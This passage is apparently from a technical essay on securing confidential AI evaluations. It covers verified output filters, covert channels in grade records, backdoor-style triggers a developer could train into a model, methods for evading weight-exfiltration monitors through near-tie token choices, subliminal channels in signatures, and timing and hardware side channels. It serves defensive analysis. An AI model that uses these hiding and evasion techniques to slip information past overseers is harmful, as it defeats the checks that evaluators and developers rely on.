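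To close that gap, the parties would also need a verified kernel. *seL4* reports a proof of information-flow security for all 8,830 lines of C in a general-purpose microkernel, a minimal kernel that leaves most services to ordinary programs. The proof also specifies how to configure the kernel so that programs stay isolated. This kernel would be an excellent base for a sandbox, but GPU drivers and AI software are written mainly for Linux, which is thousands of times larger.

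Other manufacturers' systems have comparable layers. Arm's design for confidential computing depends on firmware called the Realm Management Monitor, which isolates virtual machines from each other and from the host. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that verified an implementation of it. Amazon announced its Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025, along with its Graviton5 processors, and says it has formally verified that the engine isolates customers' virtual machines. If the proofs hold up, they bring formal verification to a large commercial cloud, which is an important step. Their value to two rivals depends on whether the rivals can examine the code and proofs themselves.

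Some proofs concern a design rather than a program. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) models the messages between the parts of an SEV-SNP system, including those for attestation and for moving a running virtual machine to another computer. Such an analysis can find flaws that would remain even if the protocol were implemented perfectly, but not programming mistakes in AMD's firmware.

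| Work | What the proof covers | What stays trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Ironclad Apps | A complete software stack and four applications, down to machine code | Specifications, hardware, verification tools |
| /Confidential | An application's machine code writes out only through a library | The library and the verifier |
| Komodo | An enclave monitor in assembly code, including secrecy | Specifications, hardware, boot software, assembler, verification tools |
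| VeriSMo | A security module in Rust, including secrecy | Specifications, hardware, Verus, the Rust compiler, a cryptographic library |
| seL4 | Information flow through a kernel in C | The compiler, assembly code, hardware, boot code |

No row in the table covers a whole evaluation, but the filter is far smaller than anything listed there. If the filter were 50 lines long and needed as much proof per line as Komodo, its proof would be about 350 lines, and one experienced person could probably write it in a few weeks.

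### Proofs written by AI

Language models have begun to do this work. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) asked models to write programs with proofs from formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, another proof language. *VeruSAGE* (2025) used 849 harder proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust, and its best combination of model and software completed over 80 per cent of them.

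These tasks came with specifications, and the second also came with the surrounding design, so the results do not mean that a model could have produced VeriSMo from nothing. They do suggest that the most tedious part of verification is starting to take less human effort. The Komodo team, for example, found that one definition about memory addresses was badly slowing its solver. Replacing it took a week of largely mechanical changes across the whole project, the kind of job a model could take over.

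Proofs are unusually safe to accept from an AI or a rival, because the checker rejects wrong proofs and a correct proof is valid no matter who wrote it. The evaluator could even let the developer's own model prove the filter correct.

This holds only if the proof is complete. Proof languages let a programmer assume a statement without proving it, which is useful while work is in progress. A model that cannot finish a proof, or a dishonest rival, may leave such an assumption in place. A single false assumption can invalidate the whole proof, since any statement follows from a contradiction. The parties should therefore list every assumption in the project and read each one. VeriSMo has over 1,000 lines of axioms and about 260 lines of trusted code, many of which describe memory and hardware. A six-grade filter should need very few assumptions.

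### What a wrong specification lets through

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but no checker can tell whether the specification is what the parties meant. A specification that sounds reasonable may still permit a dishonest filter:

| Specification | A bad filter that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is one of the 729 permitted records | It ignores the message and chooses a record that spells out nine bits of the weights |
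| The first six bytes of the output encode the six grades | It sends a key after the sixth byte |
| If the message is valid, the output encodes its grades | It sends out part of its memory when the message is invalid |
| If the filter finishes, its output is correct | It runs forever when a chosen bit is 1 |
| The value the filter returns is correct | It also writes a test question to a log |

The specification has to define which record the filter outputs for each message, not just list the permitted outputs. The first row is the most likely to mislead people, because such a list looks like a complete rule.

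Reading the specification can also take more work than expected. Komodo's trusted specifications take 4,446 lines, well over one and a half times as many as the program they describe. More than a quarter of those lines describe the Arm processor, because a proof about machine code needs an exact account of what each instruction does. If that account is wrong, the proof may not hold on the real processor. For the six-grade filter, the theorem statement should fit on a page. The processor description will be far longer, but the parties can use one that other projects have already tested.

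The parties can also test the specification by writing deliberately bad filters, such as those in the table, and confirming that the checker rejects them all. Each side has good reason to invent bad filters that the other has not thought of.

### Trusting the checker

The proof checker could be wrong too. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) each rely on a kernel, a small program that rechecks every step of a finished proof. Kernels are small enough for people to read, and some people have written independent ones. Dafny, F\* and Verus instead depend on Z3, a much larger SMT solver that usually gives an answer without a proof to check. Using Z3 makes proofs easier to write but leaves more software to trust. Ferraiuolo and colleagues, for example, list both Dafny and Z3 among the things that must be correct for Komodo's proofs to hold.

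An honest programmer is very unlikely to run into an error in a checker that hides a real bug. A rival might search for one, and AI systems that can write proofs could help find statements that a checker wrongly accepts. For a small filter, it is probably safest to prove the theorem in two unrelated systems, so that an attacker would need a flaw in both. Wheeler's second compiler protects in the same way.

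### From a proof to evidence for a rival

When a developer says its filter is "formally verified", the evaluator has only the developer's word for it. Attestation does not help, because the measurement is a hash of the program and does not show whether anyone ran the proof checker. Verus, for instance, removes all proof code when it compiles a program, and VeriSMo's developers can build their module with verification switched off to save time.

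Each party therefore has to run it. The developer and the evaluator first agree on the specification, the list of assumptions and the exact version of every tool. Then each of them, on its own machine:

1. downloads the source code and the proofs, and compares their hashes with the agreed ones;
2. runs the checker, which must report no errors and no unproved assumptions beyond those on the list;
3. builds the image from the same files, with a reproducible build;
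4. uses the resulting measurement as its reference value.

Skipping the third step would allow fraud. The developer could hand over a verified filter for checking but load an image built from slightly different source. The proof would be valid and the attestation accurate, but they would apply to different programs. If the proof covers machine code, as in Ironclad, the parties should also confirm that the image contains the bytes they checked.

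Outsiders can also repeat the verification if the specifications, code, proofs and tools are published. Microsoft's page for *Ironclad* (2014) links to all four. However, a newer version of a solver may fail on a proof that an older one accepted, and an abandoned project may no longer build. The parties should archive the tools with the proofs so that an auditor can repeat the check years later.

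Secret code needs a different procedure, because a rival cannot check a proof about a program it may not see. A public verifier could examine the code inside the enclave, as in CAT-SGX, and the attestation would include the verifier's measurement and verdict. The developer would learn nothing about the code except that it could write output only through the filter. /Confidential took three hours on one 38-kilobyte program, which would be tolerable for a test run only once, and the parties could finish this check before the developer released the key to its weights.

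## Whether permitted fields can carry hidden messages

A proof about the filter covers only what happens after the grading code's message arrives. Somebody may already have arranged for the six grades in that message to mean something else. The parties might make three separate claims about a released record:

1. It contains nothing beyond the agreed function of the model's answers and the marking key.
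2. It carries at most log₂ N bits, where N is the number of permitted records.
3. Nobody chose its values to signal something.

If both sides can read the grading code, they can prove that the record is the output of the agreed function. They can also prove a limit on how much information the record can carry by counting its possible values. For the six-grade record, the limit is 9.5 bits. But they cannot prove from the record alone that nobody used it to send a hidden message.

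### Lampson's bill

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described this difficulty in 1973 as the confinement problem. Schroeder de Witt (2026) retells his example in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, whose owner needs to bill the customer but must not learn the data. If the program writes the bill, it can hide some of the data in the exact amount. For example, charging $10.37 instead of $10.36 could signal something about the data to the owner, though both amounts look ordinary.

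Sometimes the customer can remove the channel by writing the bill and letting the owner accept or reject it. When this isn't possible, Lampson advised reducing the channel's capacity as far as the system's usefulness allows. He suspected that complete confinement might be unachievable even in moderately complicated systems.

In a confidential evaluation, a verified filter ensures that the release record contains only valid values, but other people and programs determine which valid values appear, and those choices could carry a hidden message. Having public code calculate the grades limits this, but the evaluator can still influence the grades by choosing the questions, and the developer can influence them through the model it supplies.

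### Why the record cannot show whether it is a signal

Suppose an auditor sees only the released records and wants to know whether they contain hidden messages. The argument that this is impossible has four premises:

1. Every record from a dishonest run could also have come from an honest one. A correct filter guarantees that the format will look right.
2. The auditor doesn't know what the honest record would have been. If anyone knew the grades beforehand, there would be no reason to run the test.
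3. Somebody who knows a secret, or wants to learn one, can influence the record.
4. That person can make the records follow the same pattern of frequencies as honest ones.

If all four premises are true, any check that uses only the records will pass a dishonest sender as often as an honest one. For a single record, the first three are enough. If PPFPPI is a plausible honest result, an auditor can't tell from those six letters that somebody chose them. The fourth premise matters when the auditor has hundreds of records and can look for suspicious patterns.

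In 2002, Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn supported that premise with a theory of provably secure steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking data. In their theory, a scheme is secure if no feasible computation can distinguish outputs that hide a message from ordinary outputs.

In their basic method, the sender and receiver share a secret key, which turns any output into a 0 or a 1 in a way that looks random to everyone else. To send a 1, the sender generates ordinary outputs until an output gives a 1, then releases it. Every released output is a genuine sample, so the frequencies look normal. Hostile code in an enclave could do this by rerunning the evaluation with different random numbers until the grades encoded the right bit.

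The method works only if some standard cryptography is secure and honest outputs vary. If a model always passes all six categories, the sender has nothing to choose between. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the general rule that an undetectable message cannot contain more information than the natural variation in the output. For example, suppose each grade is independently a pass 90 per cent of the time, a fail 5 per cent and inconclusive 5 per cent. A sender who has to preserve those frequencies can send at most about 3.4 bits per record, compared with 9.5 for one who doesn't mind producing odd-looking results.

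The argument applies only when an auditor has nothing but the record to check. An auditor who can recompute the grades knows what the honest record would have been, and fixing the inputs early gives a sender less influence over that honest record.

### Tests that reveal the weights

The evaluator can send itself a message without tampering with any software. The record is R = f(W, T), where W is the model's weights, T is the tests with their marking key, and f is the agreed grading function. Once the evaluator has chosen T, the record depends only on W, so the choice of T determines which property of the weights the record will reveal.

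Suppose the evaluator secretly wants to know whether the developer trained an unreleased model on the output of a competitor's chatbot. That chatbot often mentions a chemist who doesn't exist. The evaluator fills the chemical-weapons category with questions that invite the model to name the chemist, and its marking key counts the name as a dangerous answer. A fail in this category then means the developer probably trained the model on the chatbot's output. The evaluator can use the other five categories to find out five more facts in the same way.

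The attack works even though the filter is correct and the record is exactly the agreed function of the answers and the key. Robust declassification doesn't stop it either, because a program that accepts the evaluator's questions as trusted input also accepts the crafted ones.

The attack matters less if the model is already on sale, because the evaluator can ask it about the chemist as an ordinary customer. It is more serious for unreleased models and for versions without their usual safeguards. Information also adds up over repeated runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests running evaluations at regular intervals during training, and a hundred such runs could release up to about 950 bits.

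### A model that reveals the tests

The developer, in turn, can learn about the evaluator's tests by training the model to react to particular questions. Suppose the developer has discovered a new trick for getting around safeguards and wants to know whether the evaluator knows it too. It trains the model to answer dangerously when a prompt uses the trick and safely otherwise. If the model then fails the cyberattack category, the tests probably contain enough examples of the trick to change the grade.

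A model normally answers each prompt separately, so this reveals only whether the tests contain enough questions of a certain kind. The developer's code for running the model could do more, because it has access to all the prompts. It could search for any pattern across the whole test and then change the answers to produce chosen grades.

Sending hidden messages through grades harms the developer more than the evaluator, because the developer has to accept a bad grade for its own model, while the evaluator is grading somebody else's. An inconclusive grade does less harm than a fail, and a practice run with unpublished results does even less. The parties should therefore count practice runs towards the agreed limit.

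Inspecting the model beforehand is unlikely to show whether it will send hidden messages. As Schroeder de Witt points out, nobody can usually specify completely how a trained system should behave, and deliberate obfuscation can defeat attempts to read its internal workings. The developer might also have an innocent explanation for a flaw, since models often fail on unfamiliar tricks without anyone intending it.

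### What the simpler remedies cost

No published experiments seem to have tested coarser grades, shared test pools, early commitment or added noise as defences against these attacks, so the case for them depends mainly on arithmetic.

Coarser grades reduce the capacity but leave the sender free to choose what to reveal.

| What the record shows | Capacity | Records needed for a 128-bit key | What the reader loses |
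|---|---|---|---|
| Six grades of pass, fail or inconclusive | 9.5 bits | 14 | Scores and examples |
| Six grades of pass or fail | 6 bits | 22 | Whether a test was inconclusive |
| The number of categories failed | 2.8 bits | 46 | Which hazards the model failed on |
| One overall pass or fail | 1 bit | 128 | Nearly all detail |

Even a single bit can answer the question about the competitor's data. Schroeder de Witt argues more generally that limiting the number of bits does not limit the harm they can do, because a capable sender can use them to convey the most damaging fact.

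A jointly agreed pool of questions reduces the evaluator's control. Suppose the pool has 10,000 questions, 50 of them crafted, and the enclave draws 500 at random. It will draw two or three crafted questions on average, too few to decide a category's grade unless its score is already close to the threshold. Both parties should contribute to the random draw so neither can control it. Random selection doesn't help if the evaluator wrote the whole pool, because every question could be crafted.

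But a developer who reads the pool can train on it. As a compromise, the evaluator can commit to 1,000 questions and let the developer read a random 500. The parties then discard those and use the other 500 for the test. If ten of the original questions were obviously crafted, the developer would have about a one in a thousand chance of seeing none of them. But this uses up half the questions each time, and a careful evaluator will make crafted questions look ordinary.

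With early commitment, each party publishes a hash of its input before it learns anything about the other's. The developer then can't adjust its model to the tests, and the evaluator can't rewrite its questions after seeing a result. Commitment also exposes selective reporting. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best-scoring one. The parties should also commit to the random numbers for the run. Otherwise, hostile code could try many and choose among the resulting records.

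Commitment does little against the two attacks above, because the evaluator can write questions about the imaginary chemist before seeing the model, and the developer can train the reaction into the model before seeing the tests. Commitment also reduces flexibility somewhat, because nobody can correct a faulty question without starting again.

Adding noise is a poor way to limit hidden messages in so small a record. If the enclave keeps each grade with 90 per cent probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other two at random, the most that six grades can reliably carry falls from 9.5 to about 6.1 bits. But 47 per cent of records will contain at least one wrong grade. Dropping the inconclusive grade reduces the capacity by about as much without making any grade false.

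Adding noise to the scores before converting them to grades does less damage, because it mostly changes borderline results. It can hide the effect of a single question, but not of a whole category written to reveal one fact. If hostile code can influence the random numbers, it can also use the noise to send a message.

### Why honest GPU runs can differ

Recomputation is a more promising way to stop hostile code from choosing the grades. A second machine runs the same model on the same tests, and the parties compare the results. This works best if honest runs always give exactly the same answers, but on GPUs they often don't.

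This happens because computers round most decimals to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among many parallel units, and how it splits them can depend on the batch size, which is the number of prompts it is processing together.

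These small differences can change the text. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software uses those scores and a random seed to pick one. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide between them. The rest of the text may then differ too, because the model continues from a different token. Hostile code can use such near-ties to choose the token that suits its message, and the choice can pass for a rounding difference.

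In the six-grade record, this freedom matters only near a threshold. If a category needs 95 per cent to pass, a few altered words won't change the grade of a model that scores 70, but they might change the grade of one that scores 94.9. Calling all borderline scores inconclusive doesn't remove the problem, because altered words might still move a score into or out of the inconclusive band.

### Making inference repeatable

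Much of this apparent randomness is avoidable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified AI software on several kinds of NVIDIA GPU and found that repeated runs matched bit for bit if these conditions stayed the same:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, including how the software had compressed them
- the way the software divided the model among GPUs
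- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

The exceptions came from a few programs that let parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. An evaluation can avoid those programs and fix the batches in advance, which is harder for a public service whose load changes every second.

The second machine does not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of NVIDIA's chips. In a test on one attention block of a model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. The program does not cover other manufacturers' chips, and it was built for models that use all their weights for every token, whereas most leading models use only some of them.

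Another approach is to make the result independent of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published GPU programs for this in September 2025 and got identical output from 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. Estimates of the lost throughput vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives a loss of about 61.5 per cent, which a later version reduced to about 34 per cent, while Cankaya gives about 20 per cent for the original work.

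Other measurements show why commercial services hesitate to make their output repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needed repeatable output, the whole batch's throughput fell by 56 per cent. In *CoRun* (2026), repeatable versions of three common operations took between 2.1 and 5.6 times as long, and some matrix multiplications took up to 36 times as long. Both papers propose faster methods. An evaluation with a few thousand prompts could tolerate a considerable slowdown, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

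Reliability is a bigger concern. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. The tests varied the batch and how the software split the prompt and reused earlier work. Three of the four configurations matched every time with a Llama model, but all four produced mismatches in every test category with Google's Gemma3-4B.

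Vosti, the researchers' own system, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It has two machine-checked proofs, one covering the software that schedules requests and the other covering the selected GPU programs. The parties would still have to trust the GPU compiler and the link between the two proofs. Vosti was faster than vLLM's repeatable modes but slower than SGLang's.

Repeatable software could still hide the same piece of the weights in its answers every time. Qin and colleagues say that their definition does not require the output to be correct. The second machine therefore has to run software that both parties have agreed on. It also has to be an enclave, which adds another copy of both parties' secrets to protect.

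A matching result from a rerun shows that the grades follow from the committed model, tests and random numbers. It does not rule out crafted questions or a specially trained model, because either would produce the same answers again.

### How much checked text can still carry

When a checker can't reproduce an answer exactly, it can measure how far the answer departs from what an honest run would probably have produced. Rinberg and colleagues designed such a check for a company whose servers answer public queries. They assume that an attacker controls a server and hides the model's weights in its replies.

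A trusted machine logs each prompt, reply and random seed. A separate verification server then takes a random sample of the replies and processes each one in a single pass. At every position, it estimates how likely the actual token was under the recorded seed. If Aₜ is the set of tokens that the checker would accept at position t, the whole reply can hide at most:

Σ log₂ |Aₜ| bits

When only one token is acceptable, that position adds nothing. In their experiments, about 2 per cent of positions left a real choice.

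For Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take an estimated 200 days or more, instead of about one. The paper gives the rate of false alarms as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. The limit on hidden data assumes that the verification server is honest and that the attacker cannot use timing or predict which replies the server will check.

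This is a strong defence against bulk theft, but it limits hidden data much less tightly than a fixed record does. If 2 per cent of tokens offer two acceptable choices, a token can carry about 0.02 hidden bits on average. A thousand replies of 500 tokens could therefore hide about 10,000 bits, enough for 78 keys of 128 bits.

Rounding can change some tokens when an honest reply is replayed, and a hidden message could be disguised as these differences. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports that between 0.4 and 1.75 per cent of tokens differed when honest replies from four models were replayed. Between 41 and 87 per cent of replies contained at least one difference, so an alarm for every mismatch would be useless.

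Their method instead collects evidence across many replies. It gives more weight to a mismatch when the two leading tokens were far apart, because rounding is then a less likely explanation. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 per cent, as long as traffic still resembles the honest traffic used to set up the method.

The check caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the random seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. Attackers who knew the seed could restrict themselves to near-ties, and some escaped detection. On one model, an attacker sending 0.03 bits per token went undetected through 250 replies. At that rate, sending a 128-bit key takes about 4,200 tokens, or some 3,000 words. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking can limit the channel but not remove it.

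*DiFR* (2025) reports that comparing output tokens reliably finds faulty settings after 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, while comparing the model's internal numbers can reveal small errors after a single token. Neither method would catch a model that its developer had trained to send hidden messages. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude models that are intended to reveal their weights.

### Requiring one valid answer

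If the rules allow exactly one output for each set of inputs, the code can't hide information by choosing among permitted outputs. The verified filter works this way, since its theorem specifies one record for each message. The parties can sometimes do the same for more complex results. For example, if a model finds five security flaws, the agreed code can remove duplicates and sort the list so that its order can't carry hidden information.

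Sorting works when the alternatives differ only in presentation, but two correct repairs the model could write for one of those flaws can be quite different programs. The parties could ask for the shortest correct repair, taking the first in alphabetical order if several tie. But proving that no shorter one exists may be far harder than finding a repair, and the shortest may be badly written. If they accept any of 1,000 correct repairs, the model's choice can carry almost ten bits of hidden information.

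For text, the parties can require the highest-scoring token at every position, calculated with repeatable arithmetic, so that each prompt has one valid reply. But this hides rare behaviour from evaluators. A model that gives dangerous instructions once in a hundred attempts may look safe if they see only its most likely answer. They can still detect some rare behaviour by fixing 100 random seeds beforehand and requiring one reply for each.

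When a given model and set of questions have only one valid answer, the code in the enclave cannot choose between replies. But the parties still choose the model and the questions, and a different choice can change the answer.

### Activations, gradients and governed egress

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluators need to understand a model's internal workings to uncover hidden risks. To do this, evaluators usually examine activations, the numbers a model calculates while processing a prompt, and gradients, which show how a small change in one number would affect the result.

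These data are far too large to allow a tight bound on the size of a hidden message. If a model represents each token with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, the activations from one layer hold 65,536 bits per token. There is no short list of valid values, and nobody can tell by looking whether hostile code has altered the last few digits.

Activations and gradients can reveal the weights a developer wants to protect, even when their release follows the agreed function exactly. Suppose one part of a model multiplies its input by a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. An evaluator who sees the inputs and outputs for 4,096 sufficiently different cases can recover the whole grid with ordinary algebra, apart from rounding errors. Gradients can reveal weights more directly. In the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the gradient of the output with respect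 to the inputs is the list of weights.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, aims to make this kind of access acceptable to developers by combining an enclave with a standard interface that provides analytical signals without the raw weights. A governed egress pipeline, a controlled route for everything that leaves, is meant to limit how much an evaluator can extract. According to the proposal, the enclave technology is ready for use, but the tools for examining the model still need to be built and tested.

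Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has worked on what appears to be the same design. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. Confidential computing added 33 to 38 per cent to the running time when the evaluators' tools were active. Most of the increase came from switching off a shortcut that normally reduces traffic between the processor and the GPU. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave software, but their breakdown of the overhead is detailed enough to be useful.

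The test shows that people can study a large model inside an enclave with a tolerable slowdown, but not that the egress rules would stop a determined evaluator. A one-megabyte limit would prevent the theft of a terabyte of weights but leave room for 62,500 keys of 128 bits each.

A stricter arrangement would keep the activations inside the enclave and release only a conclusion drawn from them. For instance, the evaluator could train a small program to detect deception from the activations, and the filter could report the program's accuracy as one of ten bands, which is about 3.3 bits. But the evaluator would have to decide what to measure before seeing the activations, and researchers who study a model's internals often don't know in advance what they are looking for.

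## Leaks through signatures, timing, failures and hardware

Secrets can still get out even if all the activations stay inside the enclave and the filter releases only six correct grades. Hostile code may be able to influence how the enclave signs the record, when it sends it and how it responds when a run fails. The machine also gives off physical signals, and whoever owns it may be able to read its memory directly.

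### Missiles and signatures

A subliminal channel is a covert channel inside a cryptographic value, such as a signature, that still verifies normally. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, discovered the idea while examining an arms-control plan. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering how to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

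*Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020) describes a plan to move 100 American missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a surprise attack would have to destroy every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there and sign that single bit, and an American station would forward the result to Moscow. The Soviets needed a signature that the Americans couldn't forge, and the Americans needed to be sure that only one bit got out. If a sensor could hide ten more bits in its signature, it could identify its silo, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 locations.

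Simmons noticed that the signature had room for them. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), the US National Security Agency accepted that his attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the scheme, apparently because it cost too much. Parts of the story are uncertain because Simmons wrote his account about 20 years later, using notes he no longer fully understood. One reader suspects that he confused the Minuteman with a later missile. The weakness in the signatures doesn't depend on these details.

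In the simplest version, every message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The sender can pass one extra bit to an accomplice by choosing between them, and an inspector who decrypts either form sees only the expected message. Two rivals who inspect only the six grades in a signed release record could miss a hidden message in the same way.

### Why a random nonce leaves room for a message

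Many signature schemes need a fresh random number for each signature. Cryptographers also call this number a nonce, but it is separate from the nonces the parties send to make sure an attestation is new. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed how to replace the random number with a message in a signature scheme by Taher ElGamal.

Let q be a large prime number, g a public number and u the signer's private key. The public key is gᵘ mod q, where "mod q" means the remainder after dividing by q. To sign a number h, typically the hash of a document, the signer picks a random nonce r and calculates:

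a = gʳ mod q

The signer then finds the number b that satisfies:

h = ua + rb (mod q − 1)

The signature is the pair (a, b). Anyone can check it with the public key by confirming that gʰ equals (gᵘ)ᵃ × aᵇ, mod q. This check works for any suitable r, whether or not the signer chose it at random. The signer can therefore use a hidden message z as the nonce, and an accomplice who knows u can recover it:

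z = (h − ua) / b (mod q − 1)

For example, suppose q is 23, g is 5 and u is 7, which makes the public key 17. The signer wants to sign the number 19 and hide the number 3. Then a = 5³ mod 23 = 10, and b = 5 because 7 × 10 + 3 × 5 = 85, which leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 22. The accomplice subtracts 70 from 19 to get −51, which is 15 mod 22, and divides by 5 to get 3. Everyone else sees a valid signature, since both sides of the check equal 7.

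Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long. By 1998, Simmons estimated that signatures in the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits. A single signature could then carry a 128-bit key, which would otherwise take fourteen six-grade records.

This method requires the signer to share the private key, so the accomplice could also forge signatures. Anderson describes a slower method without that drawback, in which the signer tries one nonce after another until agreed bits of the signature match the message. Hiding ten bits takes about 1,000 attempts, and hiding 20 takes about a million, which is still easy for a modern processor. A 128-bit key is too long to hide in one signature this way, but thirteen signatures with ten bits each would be enough.

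### Deterministic and unique signatures

With a deterministic signature scheme, honest software doesn't choose the nonce at random. Ed25519, a widely used example, calculates the nonce by hashing a secret value with the message, so signing the same record twice gives the same signature. But outsiders can't repeat the calculation because they don't know the secret value. If dishonest software used a different nonce, the signature would still pass the check.

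A unique signature scheme, such as BLS (Boneh-Lynn-Shacham), allows only one valid signature for each message and public key. BLS hashes the message to a point on an elliptic curve and multiplies that point by the private key, without a nonce.

| Scheme | Source of the nonce | Valid signatures for one record | Can outsiders detect a signature chosen to hide a message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElGamal, DSA, ECDSA | Random | A vast number | No |
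| Ed25519 | A hash of a secret and the message | A vast number, of which honest software makes one | No |
| BLS | None | One | Yes, because any other signature fails the check |

Anderson recommends RSA, an older scheme that can also be deterministic. Basic RSA gives one valid signature per message if the signer generated the key correctly. The parties should avoid PSS, a common variant that adds random data to each signature.

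Whether the parties need a unique signature scheme depends on who can inspect the signing software. If the filter signs the record, both sides have read its code and can confirm that it follows Ed25519's rule. BLS would protect them even if that code had a flaw. But the manufacturer's software signs the second attestation report, which contains the record, and some of that software is closed. Intel, AMD and Amazon all use ECDSA for these signatures, and ECDSA needs a nonce. Hostile code that could request reports freely might request 1,000 and send out the one whose signature contained the right ten bits.

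The parties can avoid this by having the enclave create a BLS key when it starts and include the public half in its first report. The enclave holds neither the weights nor the tests at that point, so the chip's signature on the report cannot reveal them. The filter later uses the BLS key to sign the record together with the hashes of the model and tests, so no second report is needed. The main drawback is that the filter needs a more complicated cryptographic library, which the parties would have to verify or trust.

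### When the record leaves

If the filter releases the record as soon as it receives the grades, hostile grading code can send a message by choosing how long to wait. With 60 possible one-second slots, the release time carries log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. The grades and release time together then carry 15.4 bits instead of 9.5. An observer who can distinguish milliseconds could get almost 16 bits from the release time within the same minute, more than the record contains.

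The remedy is to agree on a release time in advance. If a run usually takes two hours, the filter could always release the record after three. The hardware then sits idle for an hour, and any run longer than three hours counts as a failure. The filter also needs a clock that the host cannot adjust, and hostile code must not be able to delay the filter by keeping the processor busy.

Keeping the length constant is easier. The six-letter record is always six bytes, but the signature's length can vary because a common format for ECDSA signatures omits leading zeros. Fixed-width fields solve this but use a few extra bytes.

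### Failures and restarts

A distinguishable failure adds only one possible output to the 729 records, but an attacker can leak more through failures if the parties allow a retry after each one. With 16 different error codes, a program could deliberately fail ten times and leak 40 bits before it produced a record. If every failure looked the same, only the number of failures could carry information, and a count from zero to ten carries about 3.5 bits.

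The moment of failure can also reveal information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calculates that a language model's operator could convey up to 13 bits by choosing where to interrupt an 8,000-token reply. Similarly, code that could crash on any one of 3,000 test questions could send about 11.6 bits. The filter should therefore hold the failure record until the agreed release time. Nobody then learns what went wrong, so the parties should rehearse beforehand with a fake model and fake tests to find as many bugs as possible.

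Refusing to cooperate before the run reveals nothing about the other side's secrets. After the run, a developer that operates the machine and can read the record might withhold every record that contains a fail and blame the network. The parties can agree to treat a missing record as a failed evaluation, but a real network fault would then count against an honest developer.

A dishonest host can also select results by restarting a run until it gets the one it wants. If a borderline model has a 50 per cent chance of passing, five attempts give it a 97 per cent chance of passing at least once. If the random numbers are fixed beforehand and the software is deterministic, another attempt produces the same record. The parties can also require fresh approval for each run and have their key services enforce it.

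An honest crash then forces them to repeat the preparation and approval, which took up nearly all of the 2024 trial with GPT-2. Hardware crashes should be rare, however. Using data from Meta's training of Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 hours of GPU use. At that rate, a day-long evaluation on eight GPUs would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of a hardware failure. Software errors are probably more common.

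| Leak | Example of what it can carry | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release time | 5.9 bits with 60 one-second slots | Release at a fixed time | Delay and idle hardware |
| Length | 3 bits with eight possible lengths | Constant length | A few bytes of padding |
| Error codes | 4 bits per failed run with 16 codes | A single failure record | Harder to find the cause |
| Restarts | 3 bits if someone can choose among eight records | One run per approval | New approval after an honest crash |

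These remedies control what leaves through the filter, but code can also signal by changing how hard the processor works. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone to send about 1,000 bits a second by varying a processor's power consumption. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. If the developer ran the machine, the developer's secret code could use such a signal to leak information about the evaluator's questions. At 1,000 bits a second, a three-hour run could leak more than ten million bits.

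### What attacks on the hardware have shown

People with physical access to a machine can sometimes defeat the enclave itself. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they used ordinary electronics costing under $1,000 to observe traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, a recent type. They extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and the attack also broke SGX.

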